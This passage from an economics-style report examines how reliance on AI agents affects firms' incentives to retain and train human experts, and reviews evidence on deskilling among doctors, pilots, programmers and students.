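These buyers stayed in a market full of lemons, which Akerlof's buyers would have left. Staying is worse for anyone who suffers from the errors. But the participants were individual users, whereas an insurer hiring a claims firm can demand test results and the right to inspect files. So the assumption that customers can't tell the difference is more plausible for policyholders than for large corporate buyers.

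### Reputation and contracts

A guarantee can sometimes restore the market for checked work. In the settlement example, an unchecked settlement causes $40 more in later losses than a checked one. If a firm promises to cover those losses, unchecked work costs it $90 and checked work costs $85, so checking becomes cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to compete by selling guaranteed outcomes once failures cost them money. A guarantee works only if the buyer eventually discovers the error and the firm can still pay, and it protects only the parties to the contract.

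Reputation has a similar limit. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied how the market value of British firms changed when financial regulators announced penalties against them. British regulators announce the full details of a penalty all at once, which makes it easier to separate the damage to reputation from the fine. The firms' reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines, but these losses occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When it had harmed third parties, share prices if anything rose slightly, according to the 2011 version of the paper. A VoxEU column on the findings recommended much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

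Some people who depend on a claims firm are third parties in this sense. For example, a driver hit by a policyholder must claim from an insurer they didn't choose and can't leave. The study also covers only misconduct that regulators discovered and announced, so its findings are no reason to worry less about errors that nobody finds.

The claims firm's 40 percent share of the harm already includes lost customers, so damage to its reputation is not a further reason to dismiss its shortfall of two experts. A firm whose failures mainly hurt its own customers, who notice and leave, might bear more than 80 percent of the harm. It would then keep the right number of experts without outside pressure.

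### A shared pool of rescuers

The claims firm could keep two experts and plan to hire two more whenever its agents fail, which can work very well. Suppose 20 identical firms share a pool of ten outside experts, who cost $200,000 a year each to keep ready and work as well as the firms' own staff. If the firms' failures are independent, about two firms fail in an average year, and the pool is large enough in roughly 99 years out of 100. The yearly cost to society for all 20 firms is about $25 million, compared with $31 million if each kept four experts of its own. Each firm would pay $100,000 a year for its share of the pool and reduce its own expected losses by about $260,000.

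Now suppose all 20 firms use the same model, so they either all fail or all keep running. Each still has a 10 percent chance of failure, but in a year when they fail they need 40 outside experts and the pool has ten. Ten firms get one expert each and the rest get none. The yearly cost rises to $34 million, more than if each firm had kept four experts. No firm can detect the problem from its own record, because its failure rate is the same whether the firms fail together or separately.

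Hospitals faced a surge of this kind during the COVID-19 pandemic. *When Nurses Travel* (Gottlieb and Zenilman, 2024) studies travel nurses, whom American hospitals hire for temporary jobs that usually last 13 weeks. Openings for intensive-care nurses more than tripled in the early months, and pay rose by 50 percent. In New York, openings for travel nurses reached more than 30 times their early-2020 average. The paper compares specialties that the pandemic affected with labor and delivery, where demand stayed stable, and estimates that a 10 percent rise in pay brought roughly 20 to 40 percent more nurses to a state.

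The pool worked largely because nurses could move from quieter places to busier ones. When cases peaked nationally, the distance nurses traveled responded less to local demand. A fault in a widely used AI model could be harder to handle, because it might affect every firm on the same day and leave none with experts to spare. Hospitals could also rely on nurses who had been practicing elsewhere, but claims experts may have little practice if agents do the routine work everywhere.

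In a common failure, firms would bid up the pay of anyone who could help. To a firm with two experts, a third is worth $1.6 million during a failure, or 40 percent of the $4 million in harm that person would prevent. If the pool had only ten people, pay could rise to about $1.6 million. The experts gain what the firms lose, and the prospect of high pay gives people a reason to stay available and firms a reason to keep their own staff. Economists call such price effects "pecuniary externalities" and normally do not count them as inefficient.

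Lee and Zeckhauser identify an exception in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter When Contingent Claims Markets Are Incomplete*. Price effects can make a market inefficient when people cannot sign contracts in advance that pay out only if a particular event happens. For rescuers, the missing contract might be a retainer that pays a small amount every year and a large fee during a failure. Without it, experts have to get through nine years of low pay in the hope of high pay in the tenth, and some will take other work. Governments can further weaken the incentive to stay available by limiting emergency pay. Gottlieb and Zenilman note that Massachusetts and Minnesota cap what hospitals can pay for travel nurses.

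Missing contracts can lead to too few rescuers, but they do not always do so. Stiglitz and Greenwald, in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, found that such markets rarely produce the best outcome possible under the circumstances, but this result does not establish whether they keep too few rescuers or too many. Research on financial reserves, which are like spare experts because both are most valuable in a crisis, has produced mixed results. Geanakoplos and Walsh, in *Inefficient Liquidity Provision*, proved that competitive markets hold too few short-term liquid assets when people cannot insure against their individual risks. In Gale and Yorulmazer's *Liquidity hoarding* (2013), by contrast, banks hoard cash inefficiently, much as a nervous firm might hold on to experts whom another firm needs more. Dávila and Korinek (2018), in *Pecuniary Externalities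 in Economies with Financial Frictions*, showed that the effects firms have on each other through prices can cause either too much investment or too little.

When firms bear only part of the harm, too few rescuers can end up staying available. A rescuer who can earn $1.6 million in one year out of ten expects $160,000 a year, less than the $200,000 it costs to stay ready. The rescuer would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year, but firms leave the 60 percent that falls on others out of their bids. If firms bore the whole loss, they would bid up to $4 million for a third expert and $2.5 million for a fourth, enough to pay for all 40 rescuers. Partial liability also sends the few available rescuers to the firms that would lose the most money themselves, even if another firm's policyholders would suffer more.

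## Who pays to train and keep future experts?

The claims firm's two experts started out as juniors whom someone paid to train, and so did any outside experts it might hire during a failure. If the firm decides to keep four experts, it can hire only people whose training began years earlier, at its own expense or another employer's.

### Why employers hesitate to train

An expert who can judge a back-injury claim for one insurer can do it for any other. Economists call training in such skills general training. In 1962, Gary Becker argued that competitive employers will not pay for it, because a trained worker can quit and earn the full value of the new skill elsewhere. The firm has to match that pay to keep the worker, so it recovers none of the training cost. Singh and colleagues quote Becker's conclusion that the costs and returns "would be borne by trainees, not by firms." Trainees pay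 by accepting low wages while they learn, so in Becker's account people still get enough training as long as they can afford it.

Many firms do pay for general training, and later economists explained why. In 1994, Margaret Stevens pointed out that some skills are useful to several employers, but too few for competition to push pay up to the worker's full value. In 1999, Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed that a firm can profit from general training if wages are compressed, meaning that training raises a worker's output by more than it raises their pay. The firm keeps the difference until the worker leaves. The next employer then gets it without having paid for the training, so firms may still train too few people.

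Juniors' routine work used to cover much of the cost of training them. Suppose the claims firm takes on a junior for four years, the first stage of the long training to become one of its $200,000 experts. Before the firm had AI agents, the routine claims a junior settled nearly paid for the training. Now an agent can settle the same claims for $5,000 a year, so the junior's routine work saves the firm only that much.

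| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's yearly pay | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Supervisors' time per year | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Yearly value of the junior's routine work | $80,000 | $5,000 |
| Net cost per year | $10,000 | $85,000 |
| Net cost over four years | $40,000 | $340,000 |

The training makes the junior's work worth $40,000 a year more to any insurer for the next ten years, or $400,000 in total, ignoring interest. In Becker's competitive market, the junior gets all of that gain and has to cover the cost of the training. Before the firm used AI agents, this meant working for $50,000 a year instead of $60,000. Now the junior would have to work for nothing and also pay the firm $25,000 a year.

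Compressed wages help only a little. If $25,000 of the $40,000 goes to the junior as higher pay, the firm keeps $15,000 a year. A trainee who stays for five years then earns the firm $75,000, which is more than the old cost but less than a quarter of the new one.

Even unlimited student loans would not solve the problem in this example. The junior would gain $250,000 from the training and the firm $75,000, which together fall $15,000 short of the cost. Later employers would gain another $75,000, so society loses $60,000 if the training doesn't happen, and more if better experts also protect policyholders. Training levies and subsidies are meant to cover the shortfall.

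But if agents also reduced the value of the extra skill to $30,000 a year, the total benefit would be only $300,000, and the firm would be right to stop training. A fall in the number of trainees therefore does not prove a market failure.

Employers do lose people they have helped to train. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites a study of a Fortune 500 firm that closed offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were then more likely to poach them.

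### How much practice keeps experience up?

Routine work also gave juniors their practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the loss of this practice the "Missing Junior Loop" and models it with a stock of experience, S:

yearly change in S = routine practice + simulated practice − d × S

Practice is measured as a share of working time, and d is the share of experience that people lose each year. If nothing else changes, experience settles at:

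S = (routine practice + simulated practice) / d

For example, if people spend 40 percent of their time on routine work and 10 percent on simulations, and lose 10 percent of their experience a year, S settles at 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If agents then take over three-quarters of the routine work, S falls to 3.8 after five years, 3.1 after ten, and eventually 2. Since verification cost is inversely proportional to S, a check costs 61 percent more after ten years and eventually two and a half times as much.

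To keep S at 5, people would have to spend 40 percent of their time on simulations. That takes no more time than the routine work it replaces, but unlike settling customers' claims, it brings in no revenue. The paper describes this as a change from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice." If the simulations were poor, and an hour of them taught half as much as an hour of real work, people would need to spend 80 percent of their time on them, leaving only 10 percent for checking the agents.

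Waiting for experience to fall before adding practice doesn't work well either. The paper suggests setting simulated practice at d times the shortfall from a target. With a target of 5 and routine practice at 10 percent, S settles at 3, because simulated practice shrinks as the shortfall does. To stay at the target, a firm has to pay for the full amount of practice permanently.

The equation is a simplification, and these numbers are illustrative. The equation treats an hour of practice as equally useful to a beginner and a veteran, and it assumes rather than derives that agents displace routine human work. The paper also argues that simulations cannot take people beyond existing knowledge, because a computer can automate any task it can simulate perfectly. This limit matters less for recovery, where people mostly need to rehearse settling ordinary claims by hand.

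Experts' own work may also shorten the time over which training a junior pays off. When an expert corrects an agent, the correction can become training data for the next version, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse." One expert who refuses to provide corrections achieves little, because a competitor will sell them. If agents caught up with the junior in the earlier example after six years instead of ten, the training would be worth $240,000, less than it costs. If firms then stopped training juniors, society would lose only if it still needed experts to repair the agents' failures.

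### Fewer places with the best teachers

The next generation of experts can be worse even if every junior has a job. In Ide's model, people work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert runs a project with N tasks. Machines can do I of them, and the expert hires one novice for each of the others. An expert with skill q produces:

output = q × m^I × h^(N − I)

Here m is the productivity of machines and h that of novices. Novices pick up tacit knowledge, which is know-how that cannot be fully written down, by working beside an expert, and they end up exactly as skilled as that expert. Since each expert who runs a project trains more than one novice, the least skilled experts find it unprofitable to hire anyone, and the skills of the best ones spread. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of:

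(N − I)^θ

The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. Automating more tasks raises I, which leaves each expert with fewer novices and slows growth.

The market does not correct this because novices can't pay for good teachers. A job under a top expert may be worth far more to a novice than the wage, but a bank cannot repossess tacit knowledge, so the novice can't borrow against it and can at most offer to work for free. Suppose that learning from a top claims expert adds $50,000 to a novice's later income compared with the next-best job, and that a machine is worth $20,000 more to the expert than the novice, even if the novice works for free. A novice who could borrow would pay the expert more than $20,000 to keep the job. Without that payment, the expert chooses the machine, gaining $20,000 and costing the novice $50,000. The novice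 takes a job with a less skilled expert, so junior employment stays the same.

In one of Ide's illustrations, each project has 2.7 tasks, θ = 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as novices. When automation rises from 1 task per project to 1.5, the average expert trains 1.2 novices instead of 1.7. Output immediately rises by 68 percent, partly because machines are more productive than novices and partly because the displaced novices allow more experts to run projects. But growth falls from 30 to 10 percent per period.

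| Periods after automation | Output compared with no further automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 168% |
| 1 | 141% |
| 2 | 119% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 84% |

Ide's discount factor implies periods of about ten years, so the losses take three decades to catch up with the gains. Even if the machines cost almost nothing, the discounted total of everyone's income falls by about 17.5 percent. Ide discounts future income at about 4.2 percent a year, but at rates above roughly 4.9 percent the same automation would be worthwhile.

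Automation can also speed up learning by giving experts time to supervise more projects. If the expert in the illustration could supervise two projects instead of one, 2.4 novices would be trained, up from the original 1.7. To train as many novices as before, the expert has to save at least 29 percent of the supervision time on each project. Ide shows that the gain from extra projects is always smaller than the loss from training fewer novices on each one if the supervision times of separate tasks add up, or if the slowest task determines the total. The gain can exceed the loss only if machines are much more productive than novices and automating one task also makes the others quicker to supervise.

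The effect on learning also depends on which tasks agents automate. Ide considers tasks that teach novices nothing and finds that automating them does not harm learning. For instance, a claims firm could give agents the data entry that juniors do alone and keep juniors on the cases they discuss with an expert. New technology that creates tasks for novices raises growth, because the best experts then hire more novices.

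The model's long-run growth depends entirely on novices copying their teachers, so its predicted losses are probably too large for fields with other sources of progress. Some evidence from outside AI suggests that first jobs matter. Ide cites a 2006 study of economists who entered a weak academic job market. They started at lower-ranked institutions, and their research productivity suffered long afterwards.

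### When workers can choose where to learn

Firms may compete for workers by offering them a chance to learn. Singh and colleagues study this in a model with two periods and workers who are less productive than the AI. A firm chooses each worker's involvement, h, from 0 to 1. With s for the worker's unaided skill and α for the AI's capability, output is:

when the AI works: α + δ × h × (s − α)

when the AI fails: s

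The constant δ measures how much the worker's involvement affects the result. Since s is below α, involving the worker reduces output today. The benefit is a more skilled worker tomorrow:

next period's s = s + (1 − π) × [h × (φ × π + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. If workers can't leave, the firm values their skill only as a fallback for AI failures. It invests most in the least skilled workers because they have the most to learn and extra skill raises their wages least.

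In one illustration, the AI gets half of all tasks right when it is available, but it is unavailable 45 percent of the time at first and 35 percent later. The firm then wants workers who could do about a quarter of the tasks alone. It fully involves workers who can currently do less than about 22 percent, and it excludes those who can do more than about 29 percent, letting their skill decline towards the target.

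The pattern can reverse when workers can move between two identical firms that pay the same market wage, because workers then prefer the firm that teaches them more. Involving someone who is almost as good as the AI reduces output only slightly, and extra skill raises that person's future pay the most. Under the paper's conditions, firms therefore invest most in workers close to the AI's level. This is a mixed result for the supply of future experts, since firms would help people who are nearly experts while neglecting the beginners who should follow them.

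Worker mobility can lower or raise firms' investment in skill, depending on how much workers consider what a job teaches when choosing where to work. If they give it little weight, firms invest no more than they would if workers couldn't leave, and usually less, as Becker predicted. If they give it a lot of weight, competition for workers can make firms invest more. Competition can also change when firms invest. In one example, firms leave workers out in the first period, when a rival might benefit from their new skill, and involve them fully in the second to attract them. A more capable AI raises a firm's investment when workers can leave, because it gives them more to learn, but has no effect on investment when they can't.

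Even identical firms can end up behaving differently. In another example, one firm fully involves its workers while the other does nothing and later hires from the same pool. The free-riding firm earns 7.732 per worker, about 3.6 percent more than the other firm's 7.465. The example assumes that AI is unavailable 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later, so it is a weak guide to firms whose agents rarely stop.

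The model fits juniors better than retained experts. It assumes that anyone already as good as the AI keeps that skill without practice, so it can't be used to work out how a firm should maintain its best people's skills. In the main analysis, the market also fixes wages, though a numerical extension that lets firms offer bonuses gives similar results.

### Knowledge that nobody owns

Some of what experts learn benefits people who never employ them. A software engineer who traces a rare bug gets a system working again, but a public explanation of the cause would mainly help other engineers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which people need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation. Effort produces both, but people make it only for their own benefit. An AI agent that gives people good advice about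 their own situation leaves them with less reason to make that effort.

In the model, X is the precision of shared knowledge, and the constant Σ² measures how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete:

1 / next period's X = Σ² + 1 / (X + new contributions)

If Σ² is 0.1 and people contribute 5 each period, X stays at 5. If AI halves their contributions, X settles at about 3.9. The decline can then continue, because people with less general knowledge find it harder to learn from their own cases and put in less effort. If effort responds strongly enough to its rewards and the agent's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, which the paper calls "knowledge collapse."

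This loss would occur even if every worker paid for their own training and never changed jobs. Subsidizing training would therefore not be enough unless people also had a reason to share what they learned. In the model, better sharing always makes people better off, but more accurate advice helps only up to a point.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, shared knowledge collapses completely only if AI produces no general knowledge of its own. If AI produces some, shared knowledge settles above zero. The model also assumes that knowledge of one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. That assumption is too strict for a simple insurance claim but plausible for a difficult diagnosis.

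Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, describes a related externality. AI learns from records of what workers do, and workers who rely on it add little new information to those records. They ignore this harm to everyone else, so they use AI too much. In the calibrated model, if all new workers start with very low skill, a planner who accounted for the harm would reduce average AI use from 0.88 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the long run, lifetime welfare would be 11.8 percent higher, but the gain is only about 0.3 percent once Cai includes the output lost while workers rebuild their skills. Even under the planner, some workers remain dependent on AI because catching up would take longer than a career.

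People seem to be sharing less knowledge publicly. Cai cites a 2024 study that found that weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell 25 percent after ChatGPT's release. Some of the missing posts may have been easy questions that added little to public knowledge. Cai also accepts that AI can improve without new human data where a computer can check the answers, as in formal mathematics. Computers usually can't check legal and clinical judgments in this way.

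Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares a profession's pool of expertise to a shared pasture. All employers depend on the pool, none can easily keep others from using it, and they can deplete it by cutting the junior jobs that renew it. A firm that cuts such a job keeps all the savings, while the loss of a future expert affects every employer. The pool can look healthy for years because the existing experts are still working, whereas a depleted fishery yields smaller catches.

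The comparison is only partly right, because nobody owns a fish in the open sea, whereas experts own their skills and charge for using them. If experts become scarce, their pay rises, which gives young people a reason to train. Lovett's argument is stronger for benefits that nobody pays the expert for, such as the knowledge that spreads between firms or the regulator's ability to recruit people who understand the industry. It is also strong where trainees can't afford to wait for the higher pay.

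Lovett expects the problem mainly in occupations where AI takes over the work that used to train beginners and where schools cannot easily provide that training another way. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed because people learn them largely through physical practice. Lovett presents the depletion of whole professions as a testable prediction and does not claim it has already happened.

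Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) calls the decline in junior hiring a coordination failure, since no single firm can rebuild an industry's supply of senior staff. It also argues that much senior expertise is knowledge of a particular firm's clients and history, which outside hires lack. By Becker's reasoning, a firm has good reason to pay for training in this knowledge itself, because other employers have little use for it. If the firm neglects that training anyway, the cause is more likely to be poor planning, as with the short-tenured managers in Caosun and Aral's model, than a coordination failure, and the firm's owners bear much of the loss.

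### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Two large American studies suggest that employment of young workers has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. In one, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records for millions of workers. Brookings reports that after generative AI tools became widely available, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by roughly 16 percent relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations remained stable. Because the decline is relative, it does not mean that 16 percent of young workers lost their jobs.

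Seyed Mahdi Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied résumés and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. According to Ide's summary, junior employment fell by 9 percent at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. The firms mostly stopped hiring juniors instead of dismissing them. The training example predicts this when a junior's routine work loses its value, but it would also happen if firms needed fewer experts in the future.

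AI may not be the only cause of the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Young workers tend to suffer first when firms stop recruiting. Both studies still find a decline after controlling for several economy-wide and sector trends, so it is harder to attribute the whole decline to the business cycle. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways these controls don't account for.

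Other results are mixed. Ide lists studies that found fewer entry-level vacancies in white-collar occupations exposed to AI, and similar displacement in Britain. A 2025 study by Johnston and Makridis found that employment and wages rose for younger workers, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect its data were too coarse. In Brazil, AI appeared to displace young administrative workers but help those in production. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots were widespread and had changed how people organized their tasks, but had little measurable effect on earnings.

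The two American studies date from 2025, so they capture little of the work that firms have since handed to agents. They also don't follow the young people who weren't hired. Ide mentions anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The profession may lose little if those firms train them well, but otherwise the number of juniors could recover without restoring the supply of experts. A shortage of experts should eventually raise pay for experienced people whom employers can't replace, but because training takes years, that could happen long after firms stopped hiring juniors.

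## Do people lose skill when AI does their work?

The claims firm's two experts are worth their pay only if they can still settle claims by hand when the agents fail. In the economic models, people get worse at work they hand over to AI, and studies of doctors, pilots, programmers and students have begun to test this assumption. The studies concern three effects, which researchers call deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. An expert who used to settle claims by hand may lose the ability (deskilling). A junior who has only ever approved the agents' settlements may never acquire it (never-skilling). Someone who learns the job from agents that misread a policy clause may learn to misread it too (mis-skilling). Refresher practice may be enough for the expert, but the junior needs full training, and the person who learned the misreading has to unlearn it without knowing that it is wrong.

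Most of the studies measure how well people do a task without AI, which is the ability a firm needs for recovery. Fewer test how well people judge someone else's work, as auditors must.

### Doctors who work with AI

The main evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It ran only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Given the sample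 size, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Detection fell after the clinics began using AI, but other things changed too. The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31 percent lower once the AI was in use. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and more than a third of the examinations had no recorded reason. The study also included no clinics that never adopted AI, so it can't show whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence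 of deskilling among clinicians only in this study and treats it as an early signal.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have looked less carefully on days without it rather than lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) they found per examination did not change.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least five millimeters across. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent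 with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers could not distinguish the final rate from the initial one, so the less experienced doctors showed no loss of skill and no clear learning from the AI.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The trial also can't rule out a small lasting loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher odds of finding a polyp. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and their group had gained an average of 17 months of experience by then, which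 could hide some loss.

Two other studies are also reassuring but have similar limits. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced and the best detectors kept improving. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal, but three years of added experience could again mask a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain the result.

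The Polish study is the closer match to a sudden outage at the claims firm, where experts would be working with the agents one day and without them the next. A loss of skill that fades after a few months of unaided work would still affect them on the first day. All these studies measured how well doctors did the examination themselves, and none tested whether they could tell when the AI was wrong.

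### What pilots forget

Aviation has the longest record of people supervising machines that do their former work. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

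*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Sixteen airline pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different systems turned off. They mostly flew well by hand. While descending without the autopilot or its on-screen guidance, they went off course on one of 48 assignments, although only two of the 16 said they ever practiced flying this way.

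The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer, a skill none of them practiced. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the older navigation equipment and fly to the first radio beacon, so their main difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

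The final test is the closest to auditing. The researchers secretly disabled the warnings that normally alert pilots to faulty instruments, then falsified three readings, one after another.

| False reading | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who left their altitude or heading, or neared a stall | Pilots who diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
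| Altitude | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Almost every pilot noticed each problem, but many kept following the false reading. All five who did not check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. An auditor could similarly notice that a settlement looks odd and still approve it without opening the file.

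Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so they can show that skills the pilots said they had once learned well were now weak, but not how much skill the pilots had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the simulation also made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that pilots keep these skills by mentally following what the automation does. That would help firms, because having experts follow along costs less than having them do the work by hand. But the correlation could also arise because weaker pilots are more easily distracted.

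### Programmers and students who never learn

Never-skilling is easier to study, because researchers can give beginners a new task and randomly choose who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

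Unlike most such studies, this one tested skills that an auditor needs. The quiz asked people to find errors, work out what code does and explain the ideas behind the library, but not to write code. The gap between people with and without AI was largest on the questions about finding errors. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three instead of one, and had to fix them on their own.

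Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
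| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used AI to understand the Trio library scored about as well as those without AI, and some were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. But the groups were tiny, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, the high scorers may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than an engineer who would need it again. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require even less of the user, but they didn't test this.

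A larger trial provides stronger evidence that the AI's design matters, because the researchers assigned each student a version. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high school students one of two math tutors based on GPT-4. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other had instructions meant to protect learning, such as giving hints from teachers instead of solutions. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish school took part in four 90-minute sessions.

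During practice, students with the ordinary tutor got grades 48 percent higher than students who had only textbooks and notes, and students with the guarded tutor got grades 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary tutor scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group. The guarded tutor largely prevented this harm, but its users did only about as well as the textbook group, despite their much higher practice grades. The exam tested problem solving and did not measure how well students could find mistakes in someone else's solutions.

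### Lost skill or lost effort?

People can also do worse without AI because they have stopped trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for answers until the researchers removed it without warning. In the largest experiment, people who had used AI then solved 71 percent of fraction problems on their own, compared with 77 percent for people who had never had it. In a reading test, the figures were 76 and 89 percent. An earlier fraction experiment found a wider gap, 57 percent compared with 74 percent, but it excluded people who solved too few practice problems. That rule removed weak participants from the group without AI, while those with AI could pass by copying its answers.

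The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and adults don't forget fractions that quickly. Missed practice probably explains some of the difference, and reduced effort some of the rest. In the reading test, people who had used AI skipped 8 percent of the questions, while the others skipped 1 percent. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants had no financial reason to persist. A retained expert in the middle of a costly failure would presumably try harder. Participants took the tests immediately after the sessions, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

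In the largest experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the group without AI. This fits the results for programmers, but it does not prove that hints protect skill, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who had access and chose not to use it solved 89 percent, far more than the group that never had access. Merely having access is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

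*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants used AI more often when access was cheaper, and those who asked for its help did worse when they later had to work alone.

### When AI helps people learn

The strongest contrary result comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), in which 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and wrote an essay about it. On a test immediately afterwards, students who were allowed to use AI for this work scored 6.7 percentage points higher than students who weren't, who averaged 56.3 percent. They were still 5.1 points ahead on a test a week later. Nobody could use AI in either test. Their second essays, written without AI, were also clearer and more relevant.

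The difference is likely due in part to what the AI replaced. These students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, which probably helped them on a test of knowledge. The work AI took over from the programmers included fixing errors, the skill in which they later fell furthest behind. Contractor and Reyes also found that students who used AI mainly for explanations kept their gains in test scores, while those who had it write for them lost the improvement in their essays once they no longer had AI.

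Evidence from workplaces is mixed too. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI helped customer-support staff learn. Customer support is more like settling claims than solving fraction problems is. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data-science work with AI, but not after they lost access to it. The study compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

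*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, a much longer period than the experiments covered. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted work generally improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two major competitions that ban AI. The competitions may have protected their skill, or people who used AI to support their practice may have been more likely to qualify than those who used it as a substitute. A firm could likewise use tests without AI to find out which of its juniors have learned the job, even if the tests teach them nothing.

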